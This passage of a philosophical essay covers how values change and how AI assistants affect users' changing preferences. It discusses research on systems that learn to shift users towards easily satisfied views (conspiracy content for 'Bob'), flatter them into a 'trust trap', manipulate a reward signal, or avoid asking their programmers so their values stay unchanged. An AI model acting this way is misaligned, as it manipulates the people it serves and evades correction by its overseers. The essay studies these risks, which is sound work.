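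Limiting what an adviser knows makes the adviser less helpful when the value is unforeseen. An adviser who knows only what the woman could learn in the city can't tell her much about keeping sheep. An adviser who has kept sheep for a lifetime can tell her a lot, but may no longer resemble her enough to speak for her.

Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends. If the woman has none, she may not care what this empathetic version of herself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of her motivation too. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen, but without that wish the adviser has little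 to appeal to. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the adviser further by arguing that it can reasonably want her to want only what she could rationally come to want, which depends on what it could reliably convey to her.

### Why a subjectivist should correct anything

Enoch has a more basic objection to idealising. Before relying on a watch, it makes sense to check the battery, because there is a correct time and a watch with a flat battery may not show it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct and nobody would have a reason to check. Subjectivists say that a person's desires make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they should improve those desires before consulting them.

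Subjectivists might answer that idealising gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give plausible verdicts, so subjectivists need a further reason to idealise. They might say, as Lewis did, that people try to imagine an option vividly when unsure of its worth. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his argument does not defeat a subjectivist who admits to revising the ordinary idea of value.

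Sobel answers with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. They don't need a prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer. They only want her to respond to the flavours themselves and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Likewise, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it really is. Subjectivists can therefore prefer informed desires without assuming any independent facts about value. (Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.)

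This seems a good answer as far as information goes. But subjectivists often also want the idealised person to be calm, empathetic, consistent and unbiased, and Sobel's argument doesn't justify all of that. Two people may have equally accurate pictures of an option and respond to it differently because one is calm and the other is angry. Treating the calm response as the one that counts is a further choice.

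### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess, but he came to think that this further choice undermines it. He identifies problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when someone asks which way of reflecting should settle her values. Either a blow to the head or a book can change them. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors would turn him into an egoist. Before reading it he may regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards he would regard it as an insight. He can't determine from the facts alone whether his idealised self should have read it.

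A person could rely on his present attitudes to decide how to reflect on his values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" partly does this by appealing to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But a person's attitudes to reflection may conflict as much as his other values, and he may be wrong about how to reflect. If he instead uses the method he would choose after ideal reflection, he must already know what ideal reflection is. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting procedure and decides to vote on it using the best one. Requiring that he would approve of the method after using it hardly helps, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

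A longer process doesn't remove the difficulty. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, the person could still ask whether a hundred copies thinking for a million years would have caught a mistake the ten missed.

### Two winters in a different order

The indeterminacy is easiest to see in a single life. Marta, a retired teacher, is torn between looking after people she knows and helping as many strangers as she can. She will spend one winter nursing her dying brother and another studying the arguments and figures on preventing malaria.

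If she nurses her brother first, she learns how much it means to a sick man that someone knows how he takes his tea. When she later studies malaria, she accepts all the figures but thinks they leave out something she has seen. If she studies malaria first, she comes to think that a stranger's death is as bad as her brother's. When she later nurses him, she is just as tender, but she regards her tenderness as the partiality she had read arguments against. In both cases she learns the same facts and makes no obvious mistake.

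Suppose she starts by giving people she knows a weight of 0.5. Whichever winter comes first moves that weight 60 per cent of the way towards its extreme. The second moves it only 20 per cent of the way towards the opposite extreme, because she interprets that winter in light of the first.

| | Start | After the first winter | After the second winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, then malaria | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
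| Malaria, then nursing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Marta ends up mainly caring for people she knows if the winters come in one order, and mainly helping strangers if they come in the other. Independent evidence about a settled fact would lead her to the same conclusion in either order. If one winter's evidence favoured an answer by 4 to 1 and the other's favoured the opposite answer by 4 to 1, she would end at 50 per cent whichever came first. A realist can therefore say that Marta gave the second winter too little weight in at least one of the two lives.

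A subjectivist can say so too, if Marta thinks the order should not matter. A fully informed Marta would know that the other order would have led her to different values, and knowing this might bring the two Martas to agree. But they might still disagree, because the Marta who nursed first may say that the other never learned to see a single person properly, and the other may answer that the first gave her grief too much weight.

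If the two Martas still disagree, the subjectivist can accept that Marta's values are partly indeterminate. Carlsmith thinks this reply has some force. His own idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but none of the likely ones would devote himself to eating bricks. Similarly, both Martas would regard a yacht as a waste of her savings, and both would give something to each cause. She can endorse in advance what they share, but she can't endorse 0.64 or 0.36 as what she really valued all along, because her choice of which winter comes first partly determines who she will be.

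### What there is to be uncertain about

Someone may doubt that there are independent facts about value and still feel unsure whether animals matter as much as people. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, suggests that such a person can be unsure about her idealised values, which are what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed.

Gloor imagines a reflection procedure, which consists of an environment and a strategy. The environment is whatever the person reflecting has to work with, such as time, expert help and the chance to run experiments. The strategy is how she uses it. An open-minded strategy is to learn as much as possible before settling on anything, while a conservative one is to protect convictions she already holds. Gloor thinks most people should avoid both extremes. He also thinks someone who never forms a conviction may finish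 the procedure with no definite values, because more time and information would not spare her from judgement calls.

Gloor argues that only someone with no firm convictions loses nothing by proceeding as though all good reflection led to the same place. If it does, she will get there by staying open-minded, and if it doesn't, every result is equally good to her. Marta, at 0.5, risks little by reflecting further, but a nurse who has spent thirty years caring for the dying could lose something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for a result that depended on the order of her reading.

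This is a good reason not to defer to just any reflection. But by the same reasoning, the recruit could keep his devotion to his leader, since that is also a firm conviction. So Gloor's advice seems safe only for convictions that people have already examined, including how they came to hold them.

### Reasons that commitment creates

Carlsmith's remaining problem, passivity, would arise even if reflection always led to one result. Suppose someone believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation. If she asks what she would do, the answer is that she would try to do what she should. She can't get out of this circle by learning more. At some point she has to choose without trying to match a choice she has made somewhere else.

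Chang (2015) explains in *Transformative Choices* how such a choice could be more than a whim. On her view, making a choice can transform a person by changing the reasons that person has.

Chang's explanation depends on options being "on a par", which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her test starts with a woman for whom having a child would be neither better nor worse than staying childless, and then adds a part-time nanny to the life with a child. If the two lives had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make having a child better. If the woman still finds neither better, the two lives were on a par.

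Chang calls most reasons "given" because they don't depend on a person's will. When given reasons leave two options on a par, they can't settle the choice, but a person can commit herself to one. The woman might commit herself to forming a bond with a child. That commitment creates a new reason and makes her someone for whom the two lives are no longer on a par. She may now have most reason to become a parent.

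A person can choose without committing. She might have a child because all her friends are, which Chang calls drifting, or pick an option for no reason, which Chang calls plumping. Becoming a parent could still transform her, but she would not have transformed herself by choosing.

If this is right, there are some new values we can't defer to before we hold them. Suppose the woman with the hill farm knows that she will commit herself to the sheep, and that the farm and the city are now on a par. Her forecast doesn't make the farm the better choice today, because she won't have the reason she expects until she commits herself. As with the athlete and her hurdles, the facts change in the meantime, so the reflection principle doesn't apply. She can still have good reason to try the farm, since it would give her something to commit herself to.

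### Whether a person who makes her values can be mistaken

If people could create any reason by choosing, they could never go wrong. Chang cites the philosopher Gerald Cohen's objection that a Mafioso could then give himself conclusive reason to shoot an enemy's kneecaps just by deciding to. She avoids this problem by letting people create reasons only when their given reasons, the ones that don't depend on their will, fail to settle the choice.

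This leaves much room for error. The woman may think the farm and the city are on a par when the work would ruin her health, and no commitment would then give her most reason to go. She may also be wrong about what she has committed herself to. Chang describes a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would give his life to protect the person he has lived with for decades. But on this view, when two options really are on a par, the woman can't be wrong about which to commit herself to.

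Chang therefore needs some account of given reasons. In this paper she mostly treats them as resting on facts about value, but says she could make the same points using preferences. A realist or a subjectivist could add her view of commitment to their own.

Carlsmith goes further, arguing that people must decide how far to trust the advice of each self they might become, and that they create themselves in doing so. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every good way of reflecting led to it. He accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, and says he has no worked-out account of how they can avoid being arbitrary.

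The recruit is a good test of both views. Suppose he commits to obedience after three years in the community. Chang can ask whether a life of obedience and his old life were ever on a par. If they were not, his commitment can't justify his choice. Carlsmith can say that the recruit is mistaken if the leader is a fraud, or if he is sacrificing friends he still cares about. But if the recruit knows what the leader is like and no longer cares about his friends, Carlsmith has no clear mistake to point to. Most people will think the recruit is still mistaken, which is a reason to want some limit on what commitment can justify.

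The answer may differ from one value to another. Someone could hold that people discovered slavery is wrong, that a man who comes to love pineapple has learned something about himself, and that the woman on the farm partly made the sheep matter.

### What depends on the answer

Some claims about moral learning hold whichever friend is right. A person can be mistaken about what matters to her because she has the facts wrong, as with the lawyer and the accused. If her values change, her later approval of the change is not enough to show that she has learned something. She may have good reason to begin a process before she can name the value she will gain from it, whether she hopes to find that value in the world or in herself, or to make it by committing herself.

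Other claims depend on a particular view of what makes values correct. Only a realist can say that a value might be correct even if nobody would ever accept it, however long and well they reflected. Only a realist can say that if two people still disagree about what ultimately matters after flawless reflection, one of them must be wrong, and even a realist may think that some questions have several acceptable answers. Idealising subjectivism holds that a person's informed self has authority because its attitudes determine what matters to her. If reflection could lead her to several such selves, she can defer to them only where they agree.

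The rule that people can't know the direction of a change they trust holds only if there is a settled answer for them to learn. There can be one if realism is true, or if subjectivism is true and good reflection converges. But if people create some reasons by committing themselves, the rule fails for those reasons. The woman could know that she will come to value the sheep more, trust the process that will change her, and still be right not to value them more today.

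## AI systems that serve people whose values change

Suppose the woman with the hill farm uses an AI assistant that remembers what she tells it. In September she says she plans to return to the city within a year, and asks it to argue with her if she starts making excuses to stay. By March she cares about the sheep and wants help buying the flock. If the assistant holds her to her September instructions, it may get in the way of something she has learned. But if its developers trained it to leave users as satisfied as possible, it may have steered her over the winter towards whatever would make her easiest to satisfy.

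Both risks come from a common way of training these systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which treats people's preferences as fixed. People compare a system's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward function that gives each possible answer a score. They then adjust the system until its answers score highly.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when people's preferences change, sometimes because of an AI system. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may score better by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat vegetables. She may end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the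 start.

### When the reward function can change

Engineers often describe a system's choices as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state s and takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new state s′. A fixed function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and the aim is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. Their dynamic reward version has two new parts:

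T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R(s, a, s′; θ)

The first is the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new state of mind θ′. The second is the score that someone in state of mind θ would give the step. The same step can therefore have several scores, so we have to decide whose score counts before we can say which policy is best.

θ covers anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs, moods and tiredness as well as values. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because present methods of learning from feedback can't reliably separate these things. So a change in someone's reward function need not be a change in their ultimate values.

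In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone at each step. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self when the system leaves him alone.

| | Original Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the developers add up the scores Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, showing him the content both times gives −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. From three steps onwards, the best policy by this measure is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although he starts out strongly opposed to it. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours whatever produces the highest total.

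Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change from one reward function to another but can't change back. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, then maximising the score given by the person's current reward function at each moment will favour the change over a long enough period. Any loss from making the change doesn't alter this, because it happens once and the gain continues.

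Developers could protect Bob by training the system to consider only the next step or two, but this can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait scores well today but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that considers only one step will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored training over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight ways of keeping score

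Since changing the time span doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose score should count.

| Objective | How it judges a policy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's state of mind at that step | It can favour making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's state of mind at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even over one step |
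| Initial reward | Every step by the person's state of mind at the start | It can freeze their preferences, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the states of mind the person would probably have had without the system | It rules out helping the person improve on that course, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the person must change exactly as they would have without the system | It excludes good influence too, and may leave almost nothing the system can do |
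| Myopic reward | Only the present step, by the person's present state of mind | It can favour clickbait, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better by one and as good by all the rest | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

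Initial reward gives the system no credit for satisfying preferences that it creates, but it may not be safe if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. The system will then keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers, it will draw him back in. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he will ask for more of the same. This is a form of value lock-in, in which someone's present values become so fixed that later learning can no longer change them.

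An assistant with the same objective can also lead someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant could give him the encouragement he lacks, but once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should still keep encouraging him indefinitely.

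Final reward has the opposite fault. It resembles the usual way of training language models, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A flattering or falsely confident answer may persuade them to rate it highly. Final reward also relies on people being glad afterwards, which was the mistake Harman's fourteen-year-old made.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, gives a veto to every person the user could become. Original Bob would rightly veto any exposure to conspiracy content. But the conspiracy theorist he could become also has a veto, even if the system never turns Bob into one. If the conspiracy theorist would rather see nothing than reliable news, the system can't show Bob the news, however much original Bob would like it.

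A veto also requires someone to know that the possible self exists. Carroll and colleagues assume that the developers know every reward function a person could come to have. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. But when nobody foresees the new values, assuming that developers know them removes much of the problem. When Callard took up Greek, for example, no developer would have listed gratitude to medieval scribes among the things she might come to care about.

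### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues describe a second case to show why no formula could choose correctly between Bob's reward functions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

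Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. Yet the two cases have the same actions, probabilities and scores, so any rule based only on these must recommend changing both people or neither.

One could object that the description leaves too much out. Perhaps Diana paid for the trainer and can switch it off, while Bob only wanted to watch a video about the moon landings. We might also ask whether theories with no evidence behind them would have converted Bob just as easily, or whether Diana would agree to the nudges when she was neither exhausted nor elated. Questions like these help distinguish discovery from mere change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could ever record everything relevant. Developers would also have to decide which facts were relevant,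 which is a large part of the judgement the formula was supposed to replace.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in the person as well as the system's actions. Bob could then say how much he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. This would help, but if he became one, he might be just as emphatic that he was glad to have woken up, and the developers would again have to choose between his earlier and later views.

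Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and no data from real people. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

### An assistant that remembers who you were

An assistant could also hold people back just by reflecting what they used to care about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, model this with three quantities. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the user best in the present social environment. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant,

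rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her. The other two rates are λ, how fast the assistant updates that picture, and w, how fast the user learns from her surroundings.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed, v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, some distance behind. M can keep pace only if it trails V by v/λ, so the assistant is always pulling the user back at a rate of αv/λ. Her own learning has to make up for this pull and cover the movement of E as well. If she trails E by a distance L, then wL = v + αv/λ, which gives

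L = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the user trails by 20 times the drift speed if the assistant has no influence on her (α = 0), by 40 times if α is 0.1, and by 120 times if α is 0.5. Faster updating reduces this distance considerably. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 120 times the drift speed to 40.

The user may not notice a problem. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their current values, so a user keeps relying on it however far behind both have fallen. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery from the assistant makes it harder to escape.

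They also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, in which users influenced their neighbours and varied a little at random. After a sudden change in the environment, users whose assistants influenced them more strongly took longer to recover. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. A separate run of 150 steps included a very large change at step 30. Users with α at 0.1 soon recovered, but when the run ended, those with α at 0.5 were still far from the new optimum and still using their assistants heavily.

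Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but their equations suggest a long delay. A single user who faces only one sudden change always catches up eventually. With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, about 6 per cent of the original gap would remain after 120 steps if α were 0.1, and about 37 per cent if α were 0.5. The run may have ended too early to show the rest of the recovery. The lag lasts only if the environment keeps changing, and even then the user's values continue to change. This is weaker than lock-in in the strict sense, but the difference may matter little to someone who needs thirty years to catch up.

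Slow change could also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, the social environment partly follows what people value. If it responds to people's values at the same rate as people learn from it, and the assistants have no influence, the whole system moves at half the speed of the outside forces driving it. With λ still at 0.1, this fraction falls to a third when α is 0.1 and to a seventh when α is 0.5. An observer who looked only at how well people's values suited their society would miss most of the slowdown, because the society would be slowing down too.

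### Who decides where values should go

These results assume that E is the right place for a person's values to be. Tomašev and colleagues define E by how well values work in a given society, measured by something like happiness or success in coordinating with other people. For the child in the slave-owning household, E would probably have included indifference to slaves. The model would treat an assistant that helped her keep an older, kinder view as a source of error. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish good drift from harmful drift, and that loyalty to past preferences might protect people when, for instance, a society stops respecting human rights.

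So the model shows the loss from delaying a change once someone has established that it is an improvement. The losses are also hypothetical, because Tomašev and colleagues chose the rates rather than estimating them from real users.

The same assumption affects the remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose. They suggest that an assistant should influence a user less as her values move further from E, and also update its picture of her more quickly. If it only reduced its influence, it would keep an outdated picture of her and later pull her back toward it. The combination works well in their simulations, but a real assistant would need to know how far her values were from the best ones. They accept that it would have to rely on indirect signals. If the signal were her satisfaction, the developers would face the problem of Bob again, and if it were agreement with the people around her, the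 assistant would encourage her to conform.

A more modest assistant could avoid some of these problems by letting its record of what she cares about fade unless she renewed it, and by asking her from time to time whether September's instructions still stood. It wouldn't need to know how her values ought to change. But it would treat a change caused by months of isolation the same as one caused by getting to know the sheep.

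### What experiments have measured

Experiments suggest that AI systems influence people, at least in their opinions and beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also report that Salvi and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it addressed. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

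Kanwal and Tran (2026) add evidence from social media in *Constructive Alignment*. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in people's feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being, but followed the news less.

These studies measured opinions, beliefs, emotions and habits, all of which can change while a person's ultimate values stay the same. Someone who stops believing that officials faked the moon landings may care about honest government as much as before. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask what people care about for its own sake and compare users of an assistant with similar people who don't use one. They would also have to repeat the questions often enough to know how much the answers vary when nothing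 has happened. In the study of imaginary kidney patients, they varied considerably.

The conspiracy study is in some ways the reverse of Bob's case. A system changed what people thought in a direction its designers had chosen, and the change lasted. Most people will approve because they think the theories were false and the system gave reasons against them. But a lasting 20 per cent increase in belief would have looked just as impressive in the data.

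### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. Their framework separates what a system does from how it presents options and asks for information, since a company can influence people through either. The system tries to increase a person's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, as far as it can estimate it, but only within certain limits. They propose five requirements:

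- Inner coherence limits the conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would wish, at the end, that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as little intervention or a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs shape their preferences.
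- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the judgment of a person the system has already changed. Bob's change would pass easily. Reflective endorsement therefore has to be combined with the other requirements, and epistemic integrity looks the most useful for Bob. It forbids the system to lead him to believe the theories if they are false, however much he would enjoy them later. This distinguishes him from Diana, whom nobody has deceived, using a fact the scores left out. But epistemic integrity gives no protection when the change involves no false beliefs, for example if a chatbot gradually became the only company a lonely man cared about.

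Requiring inner coherence could discourage some good changes. An assistant that compared caged pigs with a caged dog, as the bacon buyer's friend did, would add to the conflict that this requirement limits.

To bound a system's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the average preferences a person would have under the system's policy with the average under the baseline. By this measure, the honest study of wild rivers would count as no shift for the woman, because her expected change was zero, but the campaigners' course would count as one. The bound therefore permits change that a person can trust as learning and restricts a push towards a chosen conclusion.

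It would also permit a system that made her a fanatic or a cynic at random, as long as the two possibilities balanced. Measuring the typical size of the change instead would catch this, but it would also count the honest study as a large influence. Bounded influence may also rule out a truthful answer that epistemic integrity favours. If a woman with a mistaken belief about how farmers keep pigs asks an assistant for the facts, the truth might change what she cares about quickly and in a direction the developers could have predicted.

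Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They accept that limiting change from a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences are already heading towards addiction, violence or discrimination. They also say no set of limits can work without a view about which changes are improvements.

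### Serving a role instead of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether developers should aim to match preferences at all, except in narrow tasks. When someone is buying groceries or planning a journey, they can usually say how much quality or comfort is worth to them, and a single score may represent this well enough. But an assistant that helps someone for years has to deal with preferences that conflict and change. People also form their preferences from values and reasons, which a record of their choices doesn't include.

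Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference change. When people learn new facts or think harder, an assistant could try to serve the preferences they would have if they were better informed. They argue that this aim gives no guidance when people's values change through drift, an act of will or a transformative experience, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. This argument seems hasty. They count practising an art in order to appreciate it as a voluntary change, but Callard's music student can reasonably say that she knows more about music than she did.

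Their alternative is to hold each AI system to standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A personal assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy whatever its user preferred at a given moment. Such standards supply some of what was missing from the cases of Bob and Diana. People already expect a trainer to push a client who would rather stay on the couch, and they expect a news service not to recruit its readers to a cause. A music teacher may try to change a pupil's taste, but not by telling her that her friends will despise her if she dislikes Brahms.

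These expectations took a long time to develop, and a general-purpose assistant has no comparable tradition. In one evening it may act as a tutor, a shop assistant and a confidant, and what is proper in one role may be wrong in another. The woman on the farm might want a friend's frank opinion about buying the flock, but the assistant's maker earns money when she keeps talking to it. Human professions handle such conflicts with rules about when people must disclose them or step aside. Negotiators could borrow these rules, but they would still have to settle how far an assistant may encourage a new enthusiasm.

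An agreed standard can also go out of date. If the merchants of Bristol had met in 1750 to settle the duties of a good clerk, they would have wanted accurate accounts of the ships, the sugar and the slaves, but would not have consulted the slaves. Requiring everyone affected to take part is meant to prevent this, but the merchants, like the planters, would not have counted slaves among those affected. An agreement about what AI assistants may do would therefore need a way for people it had left out to reopen it. In the meantime, assistants would need to be able to tell users about those people's objections.

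## AI systems whose own values can be updated

Reopening an agreement about what AI assistants may do will achieve little unless the assistants can change too. A system's values here are the aims that guide its choices, whether a programmer wrote them down or training produced them. A system can learn its values by starting with a list of candidates and using evidence to choose between them.

### What a fixed list leaves out

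Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its river. The developers list two possible aims, bigger catches for anglers and more enjoyment for visitors, and give each a probability of 0.5. The system then learns from the town's instructions by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis about what the town values, E is the evidence, and P(H) is the probability the system gave H beforehand. If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, however well H would have explained the evidence.

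Now suppose the townspeople care about the river's wildlife for its own sake, an aim that isn't on the list. They keep giving instructions that make little sense otherwise, such as to leave a fallen tree in a stretch where nobody fishes or walks. Suppose each such instruction has a probability of 0.9 if the aim is wildlife, 0.02 if it is visitors' enjoyment, and 0.01 if it is catches. Each instruction then doubles the odds of visitors' enjoyment over catches. After updating on ten such instructions, the system puts those odds at 1,024 to 1 and is 99.9 per cent confident, wrongly, that the town's aim is visitors' enjoyment.

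A starting probability of one in a million for wildlife would have prevented this. Four instructions would have raised it to about 89 per cent, and a fifth to over 99. So the developers only needed to think of the value, even if they considered it unlikely.

A catch-all would help with part of the problem. Suppose the developers give "something else" a probability of 0.01. They must also say how likely each instruction would be under that aim, so suppose they give each of ten kinds of instruction a probability of 0.1. After five instructions about fallen trees and the like, the system is about 98 per cent confident that the true aim is missing from its list. It is no longer falsely certain, and it has a reason to stop and ask. But it still doesn't know what to do with the tree, because a value that nobody has named doesn't rank any outcomes. If a resident then suggests wildlife, someone must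 decide how much of the catch-all's probability to give it, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine that. The woman with the hill farm could estimate how a more aware version of herself would rate her surprises, but someone would need to choose which more aware people the river system should consult.

Developers might instead give some probability to every aim that they can express in a formal language. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that a system need not store each candidate value separately, as long as it can estimate their weighted sum. The list of aims could be enormous, but it would still include only those the language can express, and a system may outgrow the language in which its developers stated its goals.

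### Goals stated in concepts the system gives up

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this problem. An ontology here is a system's model of what exists. Suppose programmers tell a system to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. The goal would then refer to nothing in the model, and the system couldn't plan until it had translated the goal into the new model's terms.

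The paper proposes a method of translation and tries it on a toy case. A system believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The method looks for the correspondence between the two models that makes their predictions match best, about both the effects of moving and what the system will see. In the best result, the new right-hand end corresponds to the old one, so the goal carries over as most people would expect. The new middle position corresponds about equally to the second and third of the old ones.

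If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would have given the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5, a compromise between two readings of the goal. The person who set the goal may have chosen that position for a reason that would settle the matter, such as a light switch on the wall, but the method compares only the structure of the two models. The paper calls the method ad hoc and says the calculation becomes impractical for large models.

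Similarly, two meanings of a moral concept can agree in familiar cases and differ in new ones. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives an example in which developers train an assistant to get people's consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant later builds such a rapport with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could now mean any explicit approval or only approval that nobody has manipulated, and the old cases fit both meanings. A person would choose between them by asking why consent mattered, much as Clara did when she refined her idea of honesty, but a system that has only the definition can't choose this way.

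Programmers could avoid having to translate a system's goal whenever its model of the world changes by defining the goal as a high reading on a reward signal, which stays the same through those changes. But de Blanc objects that programmers care about the system's effects on the world, not the signal, and that the system might manipulate the signal directly.

### How a system can steer its own learning

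A system with the right candidate aims and sound concepts still has to gather evidence by acting, and its actions can affect that evidence. Suppose the correct aim for the river is now either catches or visitors' enjoyment, and the two are still equally likely. The system could score 10 if the aim is catches and 4 if it is visitors' enjoyment, and nothing it does for one aim helps the other. It treats a survey's result as settling which aim is correct.

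| What the system does | Expected score by the aim it ends up with | Expected value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys everyone and follows the answer | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 7 |
| Surveys only the anglers' club and follows the answer | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Asks nobody and works for bigger catches | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 |

If the system surveys only the anglers, it gains 3 by its own measure and the town loses 2. It would give up as much as 3 to run this biased survey.

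Developers could build such a system without meaning to. Armstrong shows how with a deliberately absurd example, in which a system is equally unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it uses its present, divided values to judge what it would do after asking. Asking is then worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, and causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The system is supposed to be learning, but it avoids a change to its values for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

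The system can correct this error by judging each later act by the values it will have at the time. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the system asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. The system still counts three deaths as worth 1.5 if it doesn't ask, so it avoids asking.

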